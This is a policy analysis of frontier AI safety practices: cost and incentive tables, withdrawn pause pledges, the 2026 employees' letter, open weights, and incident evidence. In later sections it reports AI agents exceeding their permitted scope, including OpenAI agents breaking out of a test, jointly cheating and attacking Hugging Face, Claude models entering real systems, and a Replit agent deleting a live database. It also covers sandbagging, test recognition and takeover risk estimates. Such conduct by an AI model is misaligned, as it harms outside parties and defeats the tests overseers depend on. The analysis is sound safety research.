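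| What changes | Company's cost | Company's expected benefit | Does it adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200 million | $100 million | No |
| Courts make it bear 30% of the harm | $200 million | $300 million | Yes |
| It would certainly pay a $1 million fine for not adopting | $200 million | $101 million | No |
| It has a 50% chance of paying a $300 million fine for not adopting | $200 million | $250 million | Yes |
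| Rivals adopt the measure too | $50 million | $100 million | Yes |

The last row assumes that the original $200 million consisted of $50 million in spending and $150 million in sales lost to rivals during a delay. If every developer accepts the same delay, none of them loses those sales. Even if only one developer delays, most of the $150 million is not a cost to society, because the customers buy from someone else.

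Liability cannot cost a company more than it is worth, whatever a court orders, and this limit matters a great deal in the worst disasters. A company worth $100 billion would bear at most a tenth of a $1 trillion harm. To bear the 30% in the table, it would need to be worth at least $300 billion.

The two fines roughly match the Californian and European maximums, since 3% of a $10 billion turnover is $300 million. Either fine works only if the law requires the measure, and California's law sets no minimum level of security.

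The same calculation makes it harder to explain why companies don't adopt the cheap measures. Even a company that bears only a tenth of the harm should pay $5 million a year for an audit team that lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by more than 0.005 percentage points. So a company that decides on financial grounds alone and has no such team must think the team would do almost nothing, or must be avoiding some other drawback, such as the loss of discretion.

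Real companies also have motives besides money. Their leaders and staff would suffer in a global disaster along with everyone else, and some joined the industry because they were worried about one. The company in the example would be unlikely to delay training as Anthropic did.

### Pledges to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models came close to certain danger thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do.

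GovAI traces how Anthropic changed its pledge in steps. The original 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the pledge and turned some of the stronger safeguards, including security against most state attackers, into recommendations for the whole industry.

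Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was the collective action problem, since it would lose its ability to do safety research if it fell behind. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic also cited ambiguous thresholds, slow government action and protections that no company could achieve alone.

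The point about admissions is the most persuasive of these. It counts against Anthropic's old policy and any other rule that heavily penalizes a company for finding a danger, because the company will be tempted not to find it. Anthropic could have reduced the temptation and kept its pledge by having an outside evaluator decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, but it did not.

The argument that a company would fall behind its rivals is reasonable for a long pause, but much weaker for the easy-to-keep promises that GovAI suggested. For example, rivals gain nothing if Anthropic's board has to vote on a release.

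Other companies' rules take competitors into account in different ways. Version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify releasing a model partly on the grounds that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues did not find this provision in version 2. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

These clauses can undermine each other. If two companies have each built a model that could help someone make a weapon, each can release its own on the grounds that the other would be available anyway, and neither has to accept responsibility for the result. But the Frontier Model Forum fairly replies that fixed thresholds could disadvantage developers that respect them while careless ones continue as before.

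The incentive explanation predicts all this. In 2023, promising to pause earned companies goodwill and placed little burden on them, because models were still some way from the thresholds. The burden grew as models approached the thresholds, and no law stopped companies from withdrawing the promise.

A more charitable reading is that companies learned they had designed their first policies badly. GovAI first criticized Anthropic's change but became more positive, particularly because it values the risk reports and safety roadmap that came with the new policy. It also prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, and points out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. The training delay somewhat supports this reading, since Anthropic slowed down nine months after dropping the pledge that was supposed to make it do so. But Anthropic chose the length of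 the delay itself and can end it when it likes.

### Legal deadlines

Laws have clearly affected what companies publish. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 began to apply on 1 January 2026. GovAI says Anthropic did so to meet its legal obligations. Growth in Anthropic's funding or staffing over the same period doesn't explain the timing, so this is about the clearest test of incentives in the available evidence.

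The Future of Life Institute describes the same pattern across the industry. As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks. The institute doesn't give dates for each company, so some of these updates may have been due anyway.

The law may also partly explain some steps that look voluntary. Anthropic presents its regular risk reports as one of the main improvements in version 3. GovAI observes that their content resembles that of the reports California and the European Code already expect from developers. Anthropic goes further in one respect by publishing its reports, whereas California lets developers send theirs to officials privately.

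The deadlines didn't produce strong content. The institute found that the new frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. This is unsurprising, because the laws let companies decide most of the content. Companies appear to have responded to the incentive to publish a framework on time, though lawmakers might have meant to encourage strong frameworks too.

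### Rivals and publicity

Competition can encourage safety practices as well as discourage them. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for outside evaluators within days of that offer, and signed narrower agreements about two months later.

Anthropic's policy says that if it has strong evidence that a competitor uses a more effective safeguard, it will make a significant effort to match it, provided that the cost is comparable. GovAI welcomes this as support for a "race to the top". However, the commitment is limited because competitors rarely publish enough about their security for Anthropic to know that it has fallen behind.

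For the same reason, a company that wants to slow down may ask for a law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei proposed federal legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, with states free to go further in most areas. GovAI had complained in March that Anthropic was doing less to get stronger rules than its own argument about collective action implied. According to Lotz, OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails the day Amodei's essay appeared.

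A company gives up little by supporting a law that would bind everyone, and it can do so sincerely while its lobbyists oppose particular bills. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have each taken positions on legislation that conflict with their leaders' reassuring public statements. Support for a specific bill that the company expects to be expensive would be a better sign of sincerity.

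Publicity seems to have some effect, although the evidence comes mostly from people who create the publicity. Max Tegmark told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". More than half of the companies took part in the latest survey, after showing little interest at first. Their participation suggests that companies care how they look, although it doesn't show that they have adopted any safeguards.

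Mistral seems less concerned about its grade. It came last in the index and told Axios that the method penalises open-source developers, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need. If a company's customers agree with that argument, a poor grade puts little pressure on it.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They also wanted time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

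In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked for the option to slow AI development, which is much less than a pause. The option is worth having even if nobody uses it, and someone has to prepare it in advance, for example by working out how companies would check that the others had stopped. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz argues that preparing the option should ideally be uncontroversial, because companies and governments that start too late may be unable to coordinate.

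Employees have unusual influence here because companies compete for them and cannot easily replace them. They also signed together, so no company had to speak first and risk looking less committed than its rivals, which is part of what holds employers back.

OpenAI replied that AI might one day speed up the development of frontier models so much that "the world will need to pace" progress. The company accepted the principle of pacing but treated it as a future task for the world, so its reply did not require OpenAI to do anything.

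OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, Amodei published his first essay calling for a slowdown the same month, and Anthropic delayed its own training in November. It is hard to credit the letter for these events because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents in the same month as the letter, July. People discussing the letter soon began discussing the break-in too, and *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes many people growing far more alarmed as the details came out. OpenAI's delay also followed a further security failure of its own, which explains the delay more simply than a letter signed two months earlier.

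### Where the explanations overlap

Cost, capacity and incentives explain weak protection against state hackers equally well. Strong protection is expensive, the specialists are scarce, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. If a developer stays at a lower security level, an outsider cannot tell from that fact alone whether it lacks the money, the specialists or the incentive to do more.

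Cost and incentives are also hard to separate as explanations for withdrawn pause pledges, because the main cost of a pause is the business lost to rivals. That cost falls when rivals pause too. Capacity is easier to rule out, because no company needs special expertise to stop training a model.

Anthropic's November decision has too many possible causes to attribute it to any one of them. It followed the employees' letter, the break-in, a lawsuit against OpenAI and METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It also came less than two weeks after the company raised $81 billion on the stock market, which surely made a delay easier to afford. Amodei says Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, and nothing in the sequence of events contradicts him.

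It is easier to judge why companies have not adopted the cheap governance measures, because a lack of money or staff cannot plausibly stop Google or Meta from appointing a risk officer. The more likely explanations are incentives, including leaders' wish to keep their freedom to decide, and a belief that such measures do little good. A law requiring a risk officer and an independent audit would help to distinguish between the two. Companies that had only lacked an incentive would probably comply properly, while those that thought the measures useless would be more likely to appoint a risk officer in name only.

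## Doubt about whether the practices work or are worth having

A developer that skips a safety practice because it thinks the practice is useless may be right. Most surveyed experts favour these practices, but nobody has shown that an audit or a safety framework has prevented an AI catastrophe.

A developer may think that people exaggerate the danger, that the practice wouldn't reduce it, or that the practice does more harm than good. Each doubt needs its own answer. For example, proof that the danger is real wouldn't show that an audit could catch it.

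### Sceptics of catastrophic risk

In 2024 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, attributed the industry's talk of AI surpassing humans to a "very religious" fascination, according to Fortune (2024). *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence* reports a February 2026 interview in which he called warnings of extreme AI risks "mostly distraction tactics". He thought the real near-term risk was AI's influence on how people think and vote, and pointed out that the companies issuing the warnings own the tools with this influence. By June he was accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of a "marketing of fear" meant to win rules that would stop competitors from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026).

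Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, similarly considered an AI takeover extremely unlikely and called spending all our time debating extinction "an absurd use of our time" (Fortune, 2023).

Part of this argument is reasonable, since attention and money are limited, some harms are already visible, and a takeover would require several unlikely things to happen in a row. The point about motives is weaker because Mistral would also gain from lighter rules, and a self-serving warning can still be true.

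Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, responds to sceptics by asking them to put a probability on each step. In Bengio's version, a catastrophe happens if someone builds a sufficiently capable AI (A), it becomes dangerous by at least one of two routes (B or C), and existing defences do not protect us. One of the routes is that someone instructs the AI in ways that make it autonomous and misaligned. If D stands for the defences working, and the two routes are independent, the risk is:

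P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

With invented figures, two people might get these results:

| | Capable AI (A) | One route (B) | Other route (C) | Defences work (D) | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 20% | 10% | 20% | 90% | 0.56% |
| Worried expert | 80% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 26% |

The two people's final figures differ by a factor of about 46, although they never disagree by more than a factor of five on any one step. They could now argue about whether the defences would work, which is more productive than arguing about whether the other side is religious.

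Even by the sceptic's estimate, the risk is large enough to matter. If the catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in harm, a 0.56% chance of it is an expected loss of $5.6 billion. A safeguard that removed a hundredth of that risk would be worth $56 million to society, enough to pay for an internal audit team but not for a data centre that could resist the most capable states. Moderate scepticism is therefore a good reason to reject the most expensive practices, but not the cheap ones.

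If catastrophe were the only concern, someone who put its risk at one in a million could reject even the audit team, but many of the same practices also help with ordinary failures, which Mistral accepts are serious. It warned in a statement carried by Estado de Minas' *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores que buscam 'fortalecer sua posição no* (2026) that careless deployment of AI agents had already had grave consequences in recent months. Reporting those failures would be useful even if AI could never cause a catastrophe.

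### Tests and frameworks that give false confidence

Some of the harshest critics of safety frameworks think the danger is much greater than developers admit. In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They believe that if anyone creates superintelligence with today's level of understanding, the most likely outcome is disaster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, published the piece as its writers' own opinion.

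They mainly object that a framework protects only against the dangers a developer has thought of. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where you have to avoid the mines you can detect, improve your detector, and allow for mines it can't find. Most of the frameworks dealt with known threats but largely ignored those that nobody had identified.

For example, Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the ability well enough. Yet in the same policy it promised a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that a poorly understood risk should be given a wide estimate rather than left out.

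They also object to how developers interpret tests. A test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, since a later user may get more out of it with better prompts or further training. But several developers wrote as though a model's measured ability were its full ability. Google DeepMind, for instance, described safeguards for models that "pose" severe risks. It could apply them only to models it had *assessed* as posing such risks, so a dangerous model that passed the assessment would not get them.

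Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make safety tests less reliable. A model that recognises a test may hide a dangerous ability (sandbagging) or pretend to share its developer's aims. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes such behaviour as a major practical challenge for safety testing.

An invented example shows how much less informative a test can be when dangerous models recognise it. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and safe models always pass. Dangerous models pass 20% of the time if they don't recognise the test, and every time if they do.

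| How often a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance that a model is dangerous after passing |
|---|---|
| Never | 2.2% |
| Half the time | 6.3% |
| 90% of the time | 9.3% |
| Always | 10% |

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before it is tested. If dangerous models recognise the test 90% of the time, a pass barely lowers that chance. A developer that wrongly assumes they never recognise the test would estimate the chance after a pass at 2.2%, about a quarter of the true figure. It might then relax its monitoring and end up less safe than if it had never run the test.

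An auditor can confirm that a company followed its testing procedure without knowing whether the tests would reveal a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues write that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, so people may struggle to check the oversight. An auditor might verify every step of an evaluation even though the model that graded the results was unreliable.

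These are good reasons to distrust a pass, but a failure is still informative. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it did not meet the company's safety standards. In the invented example, even a test that dangerous models recognise half the time would catch 40% of them. Such a test is worth having if the developer acts on failures and doesn't remove other protections after a pass.

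The developer also has to state what the test could have missed. "We found no sign of sabotage, but our tests would probably miss a model that recognised them" is much less reassuring than "the model is safe", but more useful to whoever decides on the release. An auditor can also report which tests a company ran separately from how much the results prove. METR was fairly open about the limits it had accepted in its assessments, which makes those assessments easier to interpret.

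Collman and colleagues go further and want developers to estimate total risk, including risk from threats they haven't identified. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. An AI developer has no accepted way to calculate such a figure, so its estimate would be much closer to a guess. They accept this but want the guess published anyway, so that others can criticise it and the developer can revise it. A wide range with reasons would probably help more with this than a single number.

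Developers have revised several of these frameworks since April 2025, so some of the detailed criticisms may be out of date. In any case, the argument doesn't justify doing less. Collman and colleagues want developers to halt any approach whose risks exceed its benefits. A company that cites the weakness of frameworks as its reason for not having one ignores that conclusion.

### The dispute over open weights

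A practice can also work as intended and still do more harm than good. This is the most serious objection to keeping model weights secret, because secrecy keeps out researchers and customers as well as thieves.

Mistral's CEO, Mensch, argues that closed AI providers keep their customers' data and compete with them. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, observes that this argument leads customers to Mistral's own products. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French council on AI and digital policy, shares the concern about dependence. Its *Dependence Day?* responds to restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The council fears that AI is turning from a mass-market product into a scarce resource that a handful of companies control. In its view, talk of existential risk helps to justify locking down the most advanced models, which limits competition and open innovation.

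The case for releasing model weights openly is strongest for people whom the leading companies might not serve. A small country that relies on a foreign company's servers can lose access overnight, but it can keep using a model it has already downloaded. A hospital's security team can use a downloaded model to check confidential software on its own machines, without sending the software to anyone. Outside researchers can also study the weights without asking for permission.

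Bengio and colleagues agree that open-weight models have unique benefits for research and customisation, but point out that these models are already implicated in many misuse incidents and that the risks spread internationally. Curating the training data is currently the hardest safeguard for users to remove, but developers must do it before training the model.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best models, depending on the capability. Advocates of openness can argue that keeping a model closed achieves little if anyone can download its equivalent within a year, though critics can reply that a few months are enough to patch a lot of software. That reply is weaker for biological weapons, because defences against a new disease usually take longer to prepare than a software update.

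The sensible choice therefore depends on the model. Publishing the weights of a good translation model would help many people and do little for attackers. Publishing the weights of a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be very hard to defend. Retraining the model for harm before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, can help a developer choose, but it wouldn't settle the argument about power. A company that keeps a dangerous model closed still decides who may use it, and researchers or smaller countries may reasonably want someone else to make that decision.

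Incident reports raise a smaller version of the same problem, since attackers could use a detailed account of a failure to reproduce it. Anthropic gives a similar reason for withholding details of its security plans. This risk is a good reason to delay publication, but a developer can still tell the authorities and other developers immediately, and publish the details after everyone has had time to fix the fault.

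### Sincere doubt or an excuse?

Outsiders can't know whether a chief executive's doubts about a practice are sincere, but they can look at what the company does about them. A sincere doubter has reason to test the practice, offer an alternative or say what evidence would change their mind, while someone looking for an excuse can stop after raising the doubt. Mistral is a useful case because its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has argued his position openly.

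Mistral does offer alternatives. In its September statement, it said deploying AI safely requires suitable computing infrastructure, proper supervision and strict separation of access rights. Constantin reports that Mistral gives business customers systems for monitoring their agents, and that Mensch thinks companies need ways to contain those agents. When he called the American safety debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", he was partly complaining that rivals had not used safeguards already available to them. In August, Mistral also released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that detects unsafe content.

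These measures protect customers who want protection. They do much less to stop someone who downloads the weights of a Mistral model to misuse it, because that person can run the model without Shieldstral or any monitoring.

Mistral shows less sign of having tested the practices it doubts. It opened its Large 4 model to the public as a preview on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. It announced on the first day that the weights were "coming soon", which makes it less likely that this was a real staged release. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that three weeks of extra training raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. Mistral says it also used feedback from the preview. The delay seems to have been mainly for improving the product. A model that gets better at finding flaws for defenders may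 also get better at finding them for attackers. If Mistral also tested the model by retraining it to do harm before releasing the weights, the results would be much better evidence for its position than Mensch's comments on his rivals' motives.

Mistral does worst at saying what would change its mind. It could do so in the safety framework it promised at Seoul in 2024. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to June 2026, was still urging it to publish a full one, and criticised its leaders for playing down frontier risk without describing any strategy for control or alignment. Mensch could write a framework without assuming that catastrophe is likely, by setting very high thresholds and explaining why he expects no model to reach them soon.

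Mensch's scepticism is probably sincere, since he has expressed it for more than two years and Mistral has built safeguards against the risks he does accept. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no framework. In October, Mensch said the company was only a few months from catching up with the American leaders, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). If he is right, Mistral can't argue for much longer that its models are too weak to need a framework. It can also clearly afford to write one, since it announced €3 billion in new funding in September.

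## How much of the risk comes from unadopted practices

If every developer adopted all the known safety practices tomorrow, some risk would remain, because nobody has solved alignment. The case for thinking that adoption would still remove much of the risk goes like this:

1. Existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.
2. Future catastrophes will resemble those incidents.
3. Wider use of existing methods would therefore prevent many catastrophes.

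There is decent evidence about past incidents, but very little about whether catastrophes will resemble them.

### Could existing methods have prevented past incidents?

The summary of the 2026 Singapore Consensus describes "many" recent incidents as preventable, but its main text says only that "some" could "likely" have been prevented with better prompts, further training, red-teaming and monitoring. The contributors' opinion deserves some weight, but readers cannot check it because the paper gives no count and does not explain how they judged each case. The methods it lists overlap only partly with weight security, incident reporting, staged deployment and third-party access.

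*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) covers 72 publicly reported incidents in which AI agents did real harm. In 44 of them (61%), the agent either acted on the wrong target (23) or used authority that nobody had checked (21). A well-known way to limit the damage is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. A company can keep the passwords for its live systems in an account the agent can't use, and require a person to approve payments and destructive commands.

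A coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists this among 487 records of events involving AI agents. Under least privilege, the agent might still have ignored its instructions, but it would not have had the access it needed to delete the database.

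Poor isolation is another recurring fault. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examines 22 incidents in which agents had effects outside their permitted scope. In 19 of them, a supposedly isolated environment had an open connection to the outside.

None of these studies measures how many incidents a safeguard would have prevented. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their registry to estimate failure rates or the effectiveness of controls. The registry includes 92 failures that no attacker triggered, 87 of which had real consequences for someone, but it does not record the many times agents worked properly. Suppose 19 out of 20 companies that had an incident lacked a certain safeguard. If 19 out of 20 companies without an incident also lacked it, the safeguard may make no difference.

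An open network connection is an easier case, because an agent with no route to outside networks cannot reach other people's computers. But closing one route may not be enough if the agent looks for another.

Public reports seldom include the model's version, its instructions or the conversation that led to the harmful action, which makes it harder to work out what would have helped. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent. Researchers have tried fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could have caused it, but a fault tree built from a news story is limited by the story's accuracy and detail.

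Existing methods could probably have prevented or limited a large share of the ordinary accidents with agents, but it would be wrong to put a percentage on that share. The 61% figure is the share with two kinds of cause, which may differ a lot from the share that least privilege would have stopped.

### Will catastrophes look like past incidents?

Most of the harm in the catalogue of 72 incidents involved no attacker. An agent that deletes the wrong database is not trying to get around safeguards. But a catastrophe might involve a terrorist, a state that has stolen a model, or a model that hides its aims, and these adversaries would look for ways around them.

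An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose existing methods would prevent 60 out of every 100 small incidents. Let r be how likely each of the other 40 is to grow into a catastrophe, compared with each of the 60. The share of catastrophes that existing methods would prevent is:

60 / (60 + 40r)

| Chance that a hard-to-prevent incident becomes a catastrophe, compared with a preventable one | Share of catastrophes that existing methods would prevent |
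|---|---|
| A tenth as high | 94% |
| The same | 60% |
| Ten times as high | 13% |

Nobody knows whether ordinary mistakes or hard cases are more dangerous, or by how much, because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of the kind people worry about. Ordinary mistakes might be more dangerous, since they are common and companies are giving agents more authority. Hard cases might instead be far more dangerous, because an intelligent adversary can aim for the worst outcome. If companies adopted the known practices, a growing share of the remaining incidents would be ones that existing methods cannot prevent.

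### What each practice can do about each danger

A catastrophe could come about through misuse, theft of a model's weights, accidents with agents, or loss of control to misaligned systems. The four practices help with some of these much more than others:

| Danger | Protecting weights | Incident reporting | Staged deployment | Third-party access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Stops attackers from running a stolen copy without filters, but not from tricking the developer's own service | Warns other developers about new methods of attack, usually after someone has used them | Gives defenders a head start, but attackers can wait | Finds weak filters before criminals do, but cannot make them unbreakable |
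| Stolen weights | Is the main defence, though nobody has built one that can resist top-priority state operations | Tells other companies how the thief got in, but cannot recover the copy | Leaves fewer accounts to exploit in the early stages | Checks that the defences exist, but gives more people access |
| Accidents with agents | Does little | Lets others fix the same fault | Reveals common faults while few people rely on the agent, but can miss rare ones | Finds gaps in isolation and monitoring |
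| Loss of control | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself out, but not to do harm inside the company | Spreads early warnings, but only about behaviour that someone noticed | Limits a new model's power at first, but a model can behave well until it has more | May find warning signs in training records, but cannot establish that a model is aligned |

Some misuse risk comes from safeguards that developers know about but fail to apply. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to catch chemical and biological misuse, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it raised its past rating of the risk, though no higher than "low". An outside evaluator could check for this kind of lapse without solving any scientific problem.

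But people can also get past a working filter. In a 2025 competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in public use. Developers have made attacks take much more work, which will deter some people and only delay others. Filters don't help with open-weight models, because users can switch them off. The Singapore Consensus warns that some developers are about to release open-weight models with biology abilities similar to those that worry the leading companies. A developer can decide not to release such a model, but nobody knows how to release one with lasting safeguards.

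Solving alignment would reduce the risk of misuse less than the other risks. A model that does what its user intends is still dangerous if the user intends to make a weapon. Even if the developer trained it to refuse, someone with the weights could retrain it to comply.

**Stolen weights.** Adopting known security practices could remove much of the risk from criminals and disloyal employees, because developers already know how to build most of SL3, the security level designed to stop them. Adoption would provide only part of the protection needed against the most capable states. The benefit also depends on how many developers improve, since a thief can steal from a less secure rival instead.

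Known practices can help most with accidents involving agents. Even preparing for an outside evaluator can help. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems without permission. The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which was discovered only after Anthropic had started gathering transcripts to share with METR that August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

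**Loss of control.** In a pilot assessment, METR examined whether companies' internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to run without permission. Access limits and monitoring reduce the opportunity. The motive depends on the model's alignment, so a developer with well-isolated machines may still have a model that would misbehave if it could.

Anthropic's August risk report gives an idea of how far safeguards can make up for this. Anthropic considers its sandboxes, reviews of code changes and other safeguards "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about, or that appears only in certain situations. It would need them most if severe misalignment affected everything a model does and nobody had detected it, but it considers them only "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm in that case.

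### Why the share depends on what else changes

The value of a practice is its counterfactual risk reduction, or how much lower the risk would be if developers adopted it and the other stated conditions stayed the same. This value depends on those conditions. For example, adoption may reduce risk by more or less once someone has solved alignment.

Here are two invented cases. The percentages are chances of catastrophe, chosen only to show how the arithmetic works:

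| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither adoption nor solved alignment | 20% | 20% |
| Adoption alone | 15% | 18% |
| Solved alignment alone | 8% | 12% |
| Both | 5% | 5% |
| Value of adoption while alignment is unsolved | 5 points | 2 points |
| Value of adoption once alignment is solved | 3 points | 7 points |

In Case 1, adoption is worth less after alignment is solved, because an aligned agent would not cause some of the accidents that strong isolation prevents.

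In Case 2, developers need both to adopt the known practices and to solve alignment. Adoption alone reduces risk only a little, because misaligned models inside well-guarded companies still cause most of the harm. Solving alignment alone also leaves a lot of risk, because thieves can steal an aligned model and retrain it to do whatever they like. Protecting the weights from theft therefore reduces risk much more once alignment is solved.

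The share of the risk that comes from unadopted practices depends on whether adoption comes before or after alignment. Together, adoption and alignment remove 15 points in both cases. In Case 1, adoption removes 5 of those points if it comes before alignment and 3 if it comes after, which is 33% or 20% of the total. In Case 2, it removes 2 or 7 points, which is 13% or 47%.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, gives a single number for a contribution by averaging it over every order in which the contributions could be added. Adoption's value is 4 points in Case 1 and 4.5 in Case 2. These are nearly the same, although the cases call for different decisions. A government that expected alignment to remain unsolved for the next five years would get more than twice as much benefit from adoption in Case 1 as in Case 2. The difference is lost in the average, so it is better to estimate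 what adoption would achieve in a particular situation than its share of all the risk.

### What caused the break-in at Hugging Face?

The same problem arises when dividing the blame for a single incident. In the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company. The incident involved both weak use of known practices and unsolved alignment problems.

Isolation and monitoring are known practices, and both failed. Installing every available update would not have contained the agents, because they used a previously unknown software flaw. A second barrier or an alarm on outgoing traffic could still have stopped them or revealed the attack sooner.

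The agents' attack on a real company and their joint cheating were alignment problems. Nobody knows how to train capable agents to reliably avoid such behaviour, especially when the same training rewards them for high scores.

With better isolation, the same agents would probably have cheated inside the test but harmed nobody outside it. The flaw in the test environment would probably also have done no harm if the agents had been aligned. Either change might have been enough, so the break-in can be both preventable with known practices and a result of unsolved alignment, and the percentages for the two causes do not have to add up to 100.

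Anthropic's four test escapes had a different mix of causes. An evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. If Claude believed this, it had some reason to think its targets were fake. But a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Correct settings would have prevented all four escapes, so they look more like failures to apply known practice than the break-in at Hugging Face does.

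Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, but has since stopped doing so. The filters against hacking were off, as they usually are in such tests.

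In the other 34 runs, the model took no such actions, so the open connection was only part of the explanation. The model's behavior also mattered, and the task may have too. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization* quotes AISI as saying that in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to wrongly believe that no solution existed. Six of the 22 incidents in that study involved tasks that agents could not complete within their permitted limits. Developers can fix impossible tasks fairly easily, but they also want agents to give up when they encounter one.

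The practical lesson of July 2026 is about isolation and monitoring, because OpenAI could have improved both but could not have solved alignment in time. That lesson may become less useful as agents get better at finding software flaws, because later models might escape a sandbox that contains today's.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in its previous report. METR's best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training (Jurkovic et al.).

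They were much less impressed by the evidence. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

If METR is right, the main reason Anthropic's models have not caused a catastrophe is their limited capability, not the known practices or progress on alignment. This protection will weaken as models improve, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that abilities could change suddenly with scale. After its pilot in early 2026, METR expected any rogue deployment to become substantially harder to shut down within months.

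METR reached a similar view about the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. In a separate review in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. These judgments cover one company's models at one time, so they provide little evidence about other developers or about models released since.

### Greenblatt's estimates and the value of time

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives some of the most specific estimates of risk from misaligned AI. Greenblatt puts the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at around 40%. This means AI systems gaining power or resources in ways that most people would consider illegitimate, which could include outcomes where many humans survive. In Greenblatt's estimates, the risk depends heavily on how much time the leading developer has:

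| Situation | Greenblatt's estimate of takeover risk |
|---|---|
| Overall | Around 40% |
| Anthropic leads by three months | Perhaps around 20% |
| Anthropic leads by two or three years and spends the time well on safety | Substantially lower, with no figure given |

The drop from 40% to 20% cannot be attributed to the three months alone, because the overall figure covers many situations, including ones with less careful developers in the lead.

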